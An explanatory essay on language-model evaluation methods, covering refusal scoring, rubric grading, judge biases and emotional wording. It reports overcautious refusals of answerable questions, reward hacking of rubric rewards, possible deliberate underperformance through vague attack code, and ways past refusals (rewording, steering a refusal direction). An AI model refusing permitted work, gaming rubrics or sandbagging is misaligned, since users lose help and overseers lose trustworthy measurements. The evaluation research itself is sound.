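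The policy fits less well in the experiment that repeats 2,579 questions with the images removed. The difference between the scores with and without images measures how much the images help. In a small fraction of cases, GPT-5 models returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing, which is sensible. Counting these answers as wrong lowers the score without images and so makes the images look more useful than they may have been.

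Xun and colleagues also made the models guess on such questions, and report that the refusals reflected real uncertainty. Forcing a guess is useful in general because it gives an estimate of *q*. If the updated model in the first example got 50 of its 100 refused questions right when forced to guess, its estimated accuracy over the whole test would be 77%. On a multiple-choice test, some of those 50 correct answers would be luck, so the evaluator should compare the result with chance.

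Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025), in *MANAGERBENCH*, also treat a non-answer as an error, but for a different reason. The models they test act as managers and choose between an option that meets the business goal but causes harm and a harmless option that misses the goal. When the harm falls on people, the model should choose the harmless option. In the control scenarios, the harm falls on cheap objects such as furniture, and the model should pursue the goal. Because a safe option is always available, Simhi and colleagues regard inaction as a failure to resolve the dilemma.

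For most models the policy barely matters, because fewer than 5% of responses lack a clear choice. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning limited to 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one):

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responses without a clear choice | Harm avoidance | Pragmatism (control scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning limited | 44.5% | 34.3% | 48.4% |
| Reasoning unlimited | 0.2% | 56.0% | 84.6% |

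The model's much lower scores on both tasks with limited reasoning could come entirely from missing answers. If non-answers were equally common in the two kinds of scenario, dividing each score by the share of responses that made a choice gives 61.8% for harm avoidance and 87.3% for pragmatism, both slightly better than with unlimited reasoning. On the same assumption, the model chose to harm people in only about 21% of cases, not the 65.7% that the raw score of 34.3% might suggest. Simhi and colleagues advise caution with the limited-reasoning configuration.

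Most of these non-answers probably weren't refusals in the usual sense. A search for phrases such as "will not choose" and "cannot choose" found none in this configuration's responses. Simhi and colleagues attribute the missing choices to the limit on reasoning. They also capped most models' output at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some long analyses before the final choice if the cap applied here. An evaluator who reported a 44.5% refusal rate would be mistaking a formatting or length problem for caution.

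In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach. They had nine models find and exploit weaknesses in 12 deliberately vulnerable systems. When a model explicitly refused, they reran the prompt and did not count the refusal as a failure, because they wanted to measure capability. Models refused in 6 of 648 runs (0.93%) of the two stages in which they write or repair attack code, and in none of the runs of the other stages.

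Refusal rates vary somewhat between models, which the average doesn't show. Three of the six refusals came from Claude 3.7 when it was writing attack code, which is 8% of its 36 runs at that stage. Rerunning can give the evaluator an answer to grade if a model refuses only some of the time, but not if it refuses every time.

Excluding refusals also leaves other non-answers in the score. Yang and colleagues infer from the low refusal rate that the models' failures were genuine incorrect attempts. But they capped Claude's output at 1,024 tokens, while most of the other models could use their own maximum. A working attack script can be longer than that, so the cap may explain part of Claude's low 11% success rate.

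### How refusals are detected, and missed

All these policies require software to recognise a refusal. The simplest method searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot". It would wrongly flag "I cannot rule out a fracture, so the answer is B", and it can miss a refusal worded unusually, such as a crisis-support message in reply to a medical question that sounds distressed. A judge model can read the whole response, but it also makes mistakes.

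Zahraei and colleagues used both methods. They ran a phrase search first, then used a small judge model, Gemma 3 4B, to determine whether the response declined to give a value on the survey's scale. To check the labels, three people read 500 responses that the judge had labeled as refusals. By majority vote, 136 (27.2%) contained a substantive answer. The readers agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.976), so these weren't cases that people also found hard to classify.

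The mislabelled responses followed three patterns:

- **An answer after a hedge.** The model says that it has no survey data, then adds something like "if I had to estimate, I would say 3".
- **A broken role.** The prompt asks the model to answer as a resident of a particular country. It answers as an AI assistant instead, and the judge takes that for a refusal even when a number follows.
- **A hypothetical answer.** The model says that it cannot give personal opinions, then offers the requested value as an illustration.

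Such errors also change the scores in the first example. Suppose 27 of the 100 responses counted as refusals contain an answer, and 22 of those answers are right. The corrected counts are 742 right, 185 wrong and 73 refused. Accuracy over all questions rises from 72% to 74.2%, while accuracy on attempts stays at 80%. The bounds narrow to 74.2% and 81.5%.

The check covered only responses labelled as refusals, so it measured the judge's false alarms but not the refusals it missed. An evaluator needs a second sample of responses labelled as answers to find the missed refusals.

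Zahraei and colleagues corrected the whole dataset using rules that they had compared with the human labels. The readers confirmed 123 of the 138 responses in the sample that the rules flagged as probably mislabelled, and disputed none of the 345 that the rules classed as clear refusals. The rules flagged 36.5% of all 218,901 supposed refusals, compared with 27.6% of the sample. That gap is too large to be chance if the sample was random, so the human check may understate how often the judge was wrong.

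The main findings survived the correction, but the results for two models changed a great deal. Zahraei and colleagues call the difference between the refusal rates on sensitive and benign questions the "safety tax":

| Safety tax | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 26 models | 7.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Models with a positive tax | 21 | 19 |
| FANAR-1.9B | 20.5 points | 1.9 points |
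| Aya-Expanse-8B | 27.3 points | 11.6 points |

The fall in the average tax came entirely from FANAR and Aya, and the tax rose slightly for several other models. FANAR and Aya tend to write long, hedged responses that wander off topic. This style made them look much more restrictive than they were, and a ranking by refusal rate would have badly misplaced FANAR.

To estimate what a model would have answered if it hadn't refused, Zahraei and colleagues took the probabilities it gave to the valid answers at the first token of its response. On 29 sensitive questions, these probabilities matched the survey results better than the answers that models gave freely. The researchers call this the "alignment veto", because safety training appears to block an answer the model already has.

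Mislabelled refusals could have produced this result by accident, since the first-token probabilities of a response that goes on to state a number might already reflect that number. But removing the flagged responses widened the gap from 0.025 to 0.030 and strengthened the evidence that it wasn't due to chance (*p* fell from 0.025 to 0.003).

The gap is still small on a scale from 0 to 1. On a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the average gap was zero with the original labels and 0.006 with the corrected ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is also between questions that models refused and different questions that they answered. This is decent evidence that refusals can hide knowledge on a narrow set of topics, but it doesn't justify counting every refusal as a hidden correct answer.

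### Scoring that rewards abstention over error

Accuracy over all questions gives a refusal and a wrong answer the same mark, zero. A model that is only 10% sure should therefore guess, because a guess might earn a point and can't lose one. If wrong answers do damage, an evaluator may prefer a score that subtracts a penalty *k* for each of them and gives a refusal zero:

$$\text{score} = \frac{C - kW}{C + W + R}$$

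If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and a refusal scores zero, a model with a probability *p* of being right expects to gain *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) by answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold *t*, the evaluator sets *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Exams for people have long used penalties like this. Until 2016, the SAT, a US college entrance test, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, which set the threshold at 20%, so blind guessing gained nothing on average.

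The choice of penalty can decide whether a model seems to have improved. The table uses the same 1,000 questions as before:

| Penalty *k* | Confidence needed to answer | No refusals | 100 typical questions refused | 100 hard questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.30 |

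Refusing typical questions lowers the score when the penalty is 1 and raises it when the penalty is 9. Refusing hard questions raises the score under all three positive penalties, which is the purpose of the scoring. The prompt should state the penalty, since the best choice between answering and refusing depends on it.

A penalty also makes grading errors affect the score more. If a grader marks a correct answer wrong, the model loses the point it earned and has the penalty deducted as well, a total loss of 1 + *k*. With *k* = 4, rejecting 8 of 800 correct answers because of their style lowers the score by 0.04, five times the effect on ordinary accuracy. Evaluators who adopt a penalty therefore need a more reliable grader.

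For some questions, refusing is the right answer. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested such cases in *RefusalBench* by altering the passages models had to use as evidence. They started from 100 questions that every leading model they evaluated had answered correctly. Small alterations left a question answerable, while larger ones introduced a contradiction, removed a necessary fact or created some other defect, so the model should refuse.

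A single refusal rate is not very informative on such a test, because about two thirds of the items require a refusal. A model that always refused would catch every defect but be useless. GPT-4o came fairly close to this. It failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Muhamed and colleagues report the two errors separately, which makes the trade-off visible.

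The prompt also requires the model to give a code for its reason when it refuses, such as missing or contradictory information. This makes refusals much easier to detect than in free text and lets the grader check whether the model refused for the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the short passages, with 73.0% of its refusals correct by this standard, but its score fell to 36.1% when the evidence came from several documents.

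### Refusals in tests of dangerous capabilities

Counting refusals as wrong is the cautious choice in most tests, because it can't overstate what a model knows. But when a developer tests whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, counting refusals as wrong can understate the risk. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 such tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50. Its accuracy is 30% over all tasks and 60% over the tasks it attempted, and it would be 80% if the model could complete every task it refused. A developer who relies on the 30% figure is assuming that nobody will get past the refusals.

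Developers shouldn't take a refusal as proof that the model couldn't have answered. Users can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request, and anyone who has a model's weights can modify the model itself. Zahraei and colleagues moved the refusal rate on their survey questions from 0% to 100% by changing the strength of a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal. When they suppressed the pattern, the model gave the answer that its internal probabilities had favoured. Questions about values are very different from instructions for an attack, so this doesn't show that the same change would release dangerous skills.

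Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" models, versions that follow instructions but have not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported results from such versions in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. If a helpful-only model attempts all 100 tasks and completes 65, the developer has a measured score of 65% instead of a range from 30% to 80%.

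The measurement isn't exact, because the helpful-only and released models have had different training and one may be better at the tasks. The helpful-only model may also refuse occasionally, so its refusals need counting too. The released model needs a separate test of how reliably it refuses, including when users try to get around its safeguards. Combining the two results into one score would make a capable model with strong safeguards look the same as a model that can't do the tasks.

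When refusals are rare and vary from run to run, rerunning them, as Yang and colleagues did, is a substitute that takes less work. Their rule covers only responses where the model clearly makes no attempt. A model that avoids the task by writing vague or deliberately incomplete code would still count as incapable, and neither a phrase search nor a refusal rate would reveal the avoidance.

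## Do rubrics keep style out of the grade?

A single verdict of right or wrong suits a question with one short answer, but medical advice, legal analysis and essays have many parts that can succeed or fail separately. For these, evaluators often give the judge model a rubric. The judge checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and ordinary code adds up the points.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses rubrics that physicians wrote. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe errors or harmful advice. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the calculation, in which any result below 0 counts as 0:

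$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total points of the criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}$$

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. A small rubric might grade two answers like this:

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +8 | met | met |
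| Names paracetamol as the usual alternative | +5 | met | met |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | +4 | not met | met |
| Advises checking with a doctor or pharmacist | +3 | not met | met |
| Says that the combination is safe | −10 | not met | not met |
| Score | | 13/20 = 65% | 20/20 = 100% |

The long answer is more useful to the patient, so it deserves more marks for helpfulness. But the model that wrote the short answer might have given the same warning signs if asked for more detail. The 35-point gap is therefore poor evidence that the models differ in medical knowledge.

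Suppose the long answer also tells the patient to take two warfarin tablets the day after missing one. This advice is dangerous, but no criterion covers it, so the score stays at 100%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, calls this problem, where a rubric lets the grader ignore anything it doesn't list, a criteria gap.

Style can also affect the grade through the halo effect, in which a judge's impression from one criterion spreads to the others. For example, an answer that explains the bleeding risk clearly but says only that "other painkillers may be safer" should get 8 of the 20 points, or 40%. If the clear explanation leads the judge to pass the answer on the paracetamol criterion as well, the score rises to 65%.

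### The case for narrow criteria

A criterion such as "names paracetamol" leaves little room for a general impression. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) require each criterion to have a yes-or-no answer and include the actual value, so "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" is acceptable but "mentions the creatinine value" is not. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading in law, finds that writing a rubric for the specific task improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else.

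Judges can apply such criteria about as well as experts. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared its grader with three physicians on 1,296 criterion verdicts. The grader's macro-F1, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.930 against the physicians' majority verdict, while the physicians averaged 0.904 against one another. The grader's agreement was lower, at 0.848, on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. One model wrote all the answers, so the check can't show whether the grader makes more mistakes with some writing styles than with others.

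*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) makes the strongest claim for rubrics. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%.

Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, and their mean scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868). Lin concludes that the judges were rewarding coverage of the criteria, and that length was only correlated with coverage. With only two families of writers, the evidence is suggestive at best. If Luna's answers were better, the judges' preference for length could have hidden the difference.

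Lin also regraded 12 of the questions with parts of the rubric missing. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer did not measurably change the judges' agreement (0.888, compared with 0.880 for the full rubric, where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable). Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. So the judges' agreement depended mostly on the official answer, though the paper's title credits the rubric. No human marked these answers, so the experiment shows that the judges were consistent with each other, but not that an examiner would have agreed with them.

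### How HealthBench handles length

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same 406 clinical scenarios. The median answer grew from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' scores rose with length, although their medical knowledge was the same under every prompt.

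OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in HealthBench and its successor for clinicians, HealthBench Professional. Longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, so the card reports length-adjusted scores. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench, 3.92 on its harder subset (HealthBench Hard) and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. Shorter answers gain points at the same rates. OpenAI estimated these rates by running several of its models at different verbosity settings.

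The adjustment can change which model seems better:

| Benchmark | Model | Mean length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| HealthBench Hard | KMed-31B | about 4,100 | about 42 | 25.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 1,700 | about 39 | 41.2 |

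The adjusted scores and lengths in the last two rows come from the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), and the unadjusted scores follow from the formula. KMed-31B is 16 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol with the adjustment, but would be about 3 points ahead without it.

The length penalty is the same for 500 characters of padding as for 500 characters of useful warnings. Developers can also adjust their systems to suit the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose developers added length guidance with the penalty in mind, cutting its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. They didn't make answers as short as possible, because those under 2,000 characters had scored worst, often for leaving out content the rubric required.

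Length matters most when a rubric mainly rewards things that an answer contains. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that 90.2% of the criteria in RubricHub, a widely used training dataset, reward the presence of something and 8.6% reward its absence. A model trained on rubric scores can learn to exploit this imbalance. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims, though the study did not establish that the rubrics caused this.

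Training on rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) used rubric rewards to train a health model, and its average answer shrank from 683 to 364 tokens.

### Do judges really score each criterion separately?

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The scores for most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, so the five criteria provided little more information than one.

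Good models are often better at several things, so their separate scores would be highly correlated even with a perfect judge. But correlations this high make those scores nearly useless for telling whether a model won on correctness or on style.

Feuer and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicted each overall verdict from the five criterion scores. If the judge had combined the scores by a fixed rule, the formula should have explained nearly all the variation in the verdicts. The unexplained share was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.9% for QwQ-32B with reasoning, and up to 90.5% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model without reasoning. Some of this is expected, because the judges were asked to consider which criteria mattered most for each request, and a formula with fixed weights can't capture that. The judges are also old models. HealthBench avoids the problem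 by calculating the total in code instead of asking the judge for an overall verdict.

Calculating the total in code doesn't help if the judge ignores the wording of the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the answers the same. The judge reversed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A perfect judge should do much better, though it might not reach 100%, since an answer that never mentions ibuprofen would fail both "recommends ibuprofen" and "warns against ibuprofen".

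### What an audit of essay graders found

Researchers who study essay grading have long measured such faults in human raters. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) applied their methods to 12 LLM judges and 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, with the hypotheses and main analyses registered in advance. To measure halo, Sunkavalli adjusted for each essay's quality and each judge's strictness, then calculated how far the remaining variation in a judge's scores was correlated across criteria. On the Portuguese essays, the correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

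The planned comparison suggested that judges showed at least as much halo as trained people, but the people had graded different essays with a different rubric. When Sunkavalli had the judges grade the same English essays on the same traits as two human raters, no judge showed more halo than the more affected rater. Sunkavalli considers the question open.

When six of the judges scored each criterion in a separate call, without seeing the rest of the rubric, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

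Differences in strictness were a bigger problem. On the Portuguese exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the strictest judge scored the same essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so an evaluator who looked only at correlation would have missed the difference. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as judge lowered scores by 133 points, which would look like a sharp decline in writing quality if nobody noticed the switch. Re-scoring a fixed set of 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied.

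The layout of the rubric can also affect scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the answers fixed, changed the order of the score descriptions, and replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals. The effects were mostly modest. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on one benchmark rose from 0.57 to 0.60 when the descriptions were in random order. The small Qwen3-8B was less stable, and its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores on a set of 320 answers fell from 0.66 to 0.51. As the essay audit shows, correlations can stay the same while all the scores move up or down.

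### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Using several judges doesn't solve these problems if they all make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive LLM judges and two typed decision models, which return probabilities without writing text, on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels.

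On criteria with several levels, such as a rating from 1 to 5, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels in all seven datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at the errors that Jev, one of the decision models, made most confidently. The LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. These patterns remained when the LLM judges read the whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time, so scoring each criterion in a separate call may reduce halo without removing the errors that judges share.

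The human labels are also flawed. In one dataset, HelpSteer2, ratings for correctness correlated at 0.94 with ratings for overall helpfulness, so people may have let one impression affect both. In another, which compares answers by ChatGPT and Reddit users, knowing who wrote an answer was enough to predict 68.1% of the labels, and no judge did significantly better. As with the MT-Bench votes, a judge could therefore match these labels by relying on style.

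### Separate flags for fact and tone

A grader can also check directly whether only the tone of an answer has changed. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of four invented studies: one with a real effect, one with a confound (another factor that explained the apparent effect), one with a reliable finding of no effect, and one too small to settle the question. They told the model to write a neutral report, write an honest one, search for anything significant, or give brutal criticism. They ran each combination of study and instruction 30 times, for a total of 480 responses.

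An LLM judge compared each response with the correct interpretation and set two flags, one for a changed factual conclusion and one for a changed tone with the conclusion intact. Adding up the results for the four studies gives:

| Instruction | Factual flag | Tone flag |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| Honest | 4 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Search for significance | 31 of 120 | 74 of 120 |
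| Brutal criticism | 52 of 120 | 115 of 120 |

The confounded study shows why it is useful to flag tone and factual changes separately. When the criticism was brutal, the judge flagged the tone of 25 of the 30 responses but found no factual change in any of them. A single accuracy score might have mixed the two.

Balani and Panda attribute nearly all the factual changes to brutal criticism of the real effect (29 of 30 responses) and a search for significance in the study that was too small (30 of 30). These two combinations account for 59 of the 88 factual flags. Another 21 came from brutal criticism of the small study, which they don't mention when discussing factual changes.

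The flags also overlap, although their definitions should rule this out. The tone flag is supposed to mean that the conclusion stayed the same, but at least 81 of the 199 responses with a tone flag also had a factual flag. The judge seems to have used the tone flag for any change of tone.

Balani and Panda report no comparison of either flag with human labels, and they don't name the model or the judge. Brutal criticism of the reliable null result produced many hedges (7.3 per response on average) but only two factual flags, which is some evidence that the judge didn't mistake heavy hedging for a changed conclusion. A human check of a few dozen responses would have been better evidence.

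### Writing a rubric that resists style

Facts and presentation need separate criteria and separate subtotals. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three human raters scored 24 essays by language models and six by Korean students on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays scored 18.4 points higher on average, and 8.2 of those points came from spelling and a suitable register. That is a legitimate advantage in a writing test, but the total alone wouldn't show where it came from. Rubrics are better without style criteria that the task doesn't need, and *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) recommends discouraging them. It found that rubric-based judges generally chose the better answer less often when the worse one was longer or used markdown.

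For factual criteria, the judge should have the official answer, or at least the specific value to look for. Scoring each criterion in a separate call may be worthwhile where halo effects are a concern. In Rao and Callison-Burch's runs with LLM judges, this cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as scoring the whole rubric at once.

A rubric also needs a penalty for false additions, including ones its author didn't foresee. In the warfarin example, the evaluator could add a criterion worth −10 points for any other false or unsafe advice. The long answer that includes the advice to double the dose would then score 10/20, or 50%, below the short answer's 65%. If the rubric contained only the two factual criteria and the new penalty, the short answer would score 100% and the long one 23%.

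To apply such a criterion, the judge has to recognise errors that the answer key doesn't mention. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives its judge tools for checking claims and caps the score when an essential claim proves false. *Eat Your Precision* splits the answer into passages and credits only those that are both necessary and correct, so even true padding lowers the score.

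Before using the rubric, the evaluator can test it on altered answers, as *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does. Changes to layout, wording or length that preserve the content should not affect the score, but a rewrite that makes the answer fail a criterion should change the verdict.

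## Does emotional wording lower accuracy or only the grade?

Suppose a user asks for 15% of 80, and the reference answer is 12. Emotional wording can appear in the question ("I've had an awful day. What's 15% of 80?") or in the answer ("Don't worry, we'll sort this out together! It's 12."). It can also come from training that makes the model write warmly to everyone.

Emotional wording in a question may change the model's response and whether it is correct. If the correct answer is 12 and a warm response gives 12, it can lose marks only through a grading error. Training a model to be warm may change both its answers and how they are graded, so a lower score could come from either.

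### Emotion in the question

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote the sentences to express one of six emotions without changing the question, such as "I feel like crying over this mess". Across three models, the average effect on accuracy was close to zero. The results varied most on SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt. A stated feeling may affect answers more when the question is about people's feelings and intentions.

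Zhao and colleagues also varied the position of the emotional sentence in GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Across four models, six emotions and three positions, every score was between 1.8 points below and 0.7 points above the same model's score without emotional wording. Stronger wording ("I am extremely sad" instead of "I am sad") made little difference on medical questions, and sentences written by people had about the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

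Scores fell more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points, when the researchers paraphrased the arithmetic problem itself in emotional language. The larger drop doesn't show an effect of emotion, because any paraphrase can make unclear a detail that the solution needs. A neutral paraphrase would have been the right comparison.

Automatic grading is unlikely to have hidden a large effect on accuracy. The graders compared only numbers and option labels, so a grading artifact would have had to cancel a real change of about the same size in many separate tests.

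Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found larger effects with a test called EMOFACT. They took 1,664 questions from ten benchmarks and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one. They tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, before and after further training.

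The largest fall in medical accuracy was on Medical-o1, a set of medical reasoning questions with written answers. The untrained Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. Shi and colleagues report that it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. The position of the emotional sentence mattered a great deal:

| Test (untrained Llama-3.1-8B) | No emotion | Emotion before the question | Emotion after the question |
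|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-o1, written answers | 43% | 42% | 17% |
| MedQA, multiple choice | 61% | 66% | 64% |
| GSM8K, arithmetic | 44% | 53% | 57% |
| TriviaQA, short factual answers | 69% | 66% | 64% |

Emotion did not lower this model's score on multiple-choice medical questions, so the fall on Medical-o1 probably isn't a loss of medical knowledge. One of the desperate sentences describes the user as "drowning in despair with no way to break free". When a prompt ends that way, a message of support is reasonable, though a better response would also answer the question. The judge only had to check whether the final answer matched the reference, so it was right to mark a response without an answer as incorrect. These crisis messages are a change in behaviour, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many there were, so we don't know how much of the fall they explain.

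The same behaviour could explain an apparent improvement on MASK, another benchmark in the set. MASK pressures models to write things they don't believe, such as an article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. The untrained Llama model's honesty score was 36% without emotion, 35% with emotion before the request and 60% with emotion after it. A model that comforts the user instead of writing the article would probably count as honest, because it avoids writing anything false. Shi and colleagues instead suggest that emotional wording makes the model more careful.

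Smaller differences in EMOFACT deserve little weight. EMOFACT and Shi and colleagues' main tests both use all 164 problems of HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Without emotional wording, the untrained Llama model solved 43% of the problems in the main tests and 51% in EMOFACT. This 8-point difference is larger than many of the reported effects of emotional wording.

Zhao and colleagues' emotional sentences mostly express a feeling about the task or the assistant, while some of EMOFACT's describe a personal crisis. Zhao and colleagues also tested larger models. Together, the results suggest that ordinary emotional wording rarely affects accuracy on questions with fixed answers, but that signs of serious distress can lead a small model to respond to the distress instead of answering the question.

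### A warm or emotional tone in the answer

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, ran a matched-pair test of emotional tone as part of CALM, a set of tests for 12 biases in LLM judges. They started with 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions, one better than the other. GPT-4o then rewrote one answer in an emotional tone, and the judges compared the pair again without a reference answer. The table shows how often the verdict changed, with repetition and padding for comparison:

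| Judge | Same pair repeated | One answer padded | One answer made emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.0% | 8.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 2.3% | 30.1% |
| GLM-4 | 3.0% | 11.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.6% | 11.6% | 34.9% |

Emotional wording changed far more verdicts than padding did. The judges generally preferred the unemotional version. They chose the better answer less often when it was worded emotionally, and more often when the worse answer was worded that way. Fearful wording had the largest effect and cheerful wording the smallest.

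These rewrites were much stranger than ordinary warmth. In one example, the answer to a comparison of two decimals adds that the result "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". A judge asked to pick the better answer could fairly object to that line for reasons other than correctness. The judges also date from 2024, and Lukassen and colleagues' tests suggest that newer language models have lost many of these biases. CALM shows that tone could change a judge's choice between two answers when the judge had no reference answer, but it is much weaker evidence about a judge that checks one warm answer against the correct one.

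Warm answers can also lose points when a parser grades them. Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to write like the user's closest friend, and its score on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. On the multiple-choice questions of MedQA, the same instruction lowered the score by only 2.4 points. TriviaQA's grader required an exact match after minor clean-up, and they acknowledge that it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, so some of the 11-point fall may come from the grading rather than from wrong answers.

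With the same instruction, GPT-4o-mini's score on HumanEval rose from 69% to 84%. The friendly tone probably didn't improve its programming. The friendly prompt was also much longer and more detailed than the minimal one, and it may have changed how the model laid out its code. Comparing two prompts can't show which of these explanations is right.

### Training a model to be warm

The main evidence that warmth reduces accuracy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, 2026). They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in a warmer tone while preserving their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version.

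The models gave free-text answers to test questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA and a set about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The rise was 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation set and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to about 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer. Agreeing with such an answer is a form of sycophancy. The range of 10 to 30 points in the study's abstract fits these harder conditions better than the plain questions.

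The warm models' answers were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877), and longer answers tended to be more accurate. After adjustment for length, the effect of warmth training was still 6.99 points. Whether to adjust for length depends on whether the training lowered accuracy partly by making answers shorter.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the models on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the study, give the scores for each model before and after warmth training:

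| Model | Free-text questions | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 70.7% → 70.5% | 63.8% → 55.2% | 77.1% → 75.2% |
| Llama-70B | 78.5% → 73.7% | 83.4% → 83.3% | 89.3% → 88.9% |
| Mistral-Small | 83.0% → 67.9% | 70.5% → 70.5% | 84.9% → 82.2% |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% → 73.0% | 81.7% → 82.9% | 86.3% → 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 91.9% → 87.8% | 84.3% → 82.2% | 85.9% → 86.7% |

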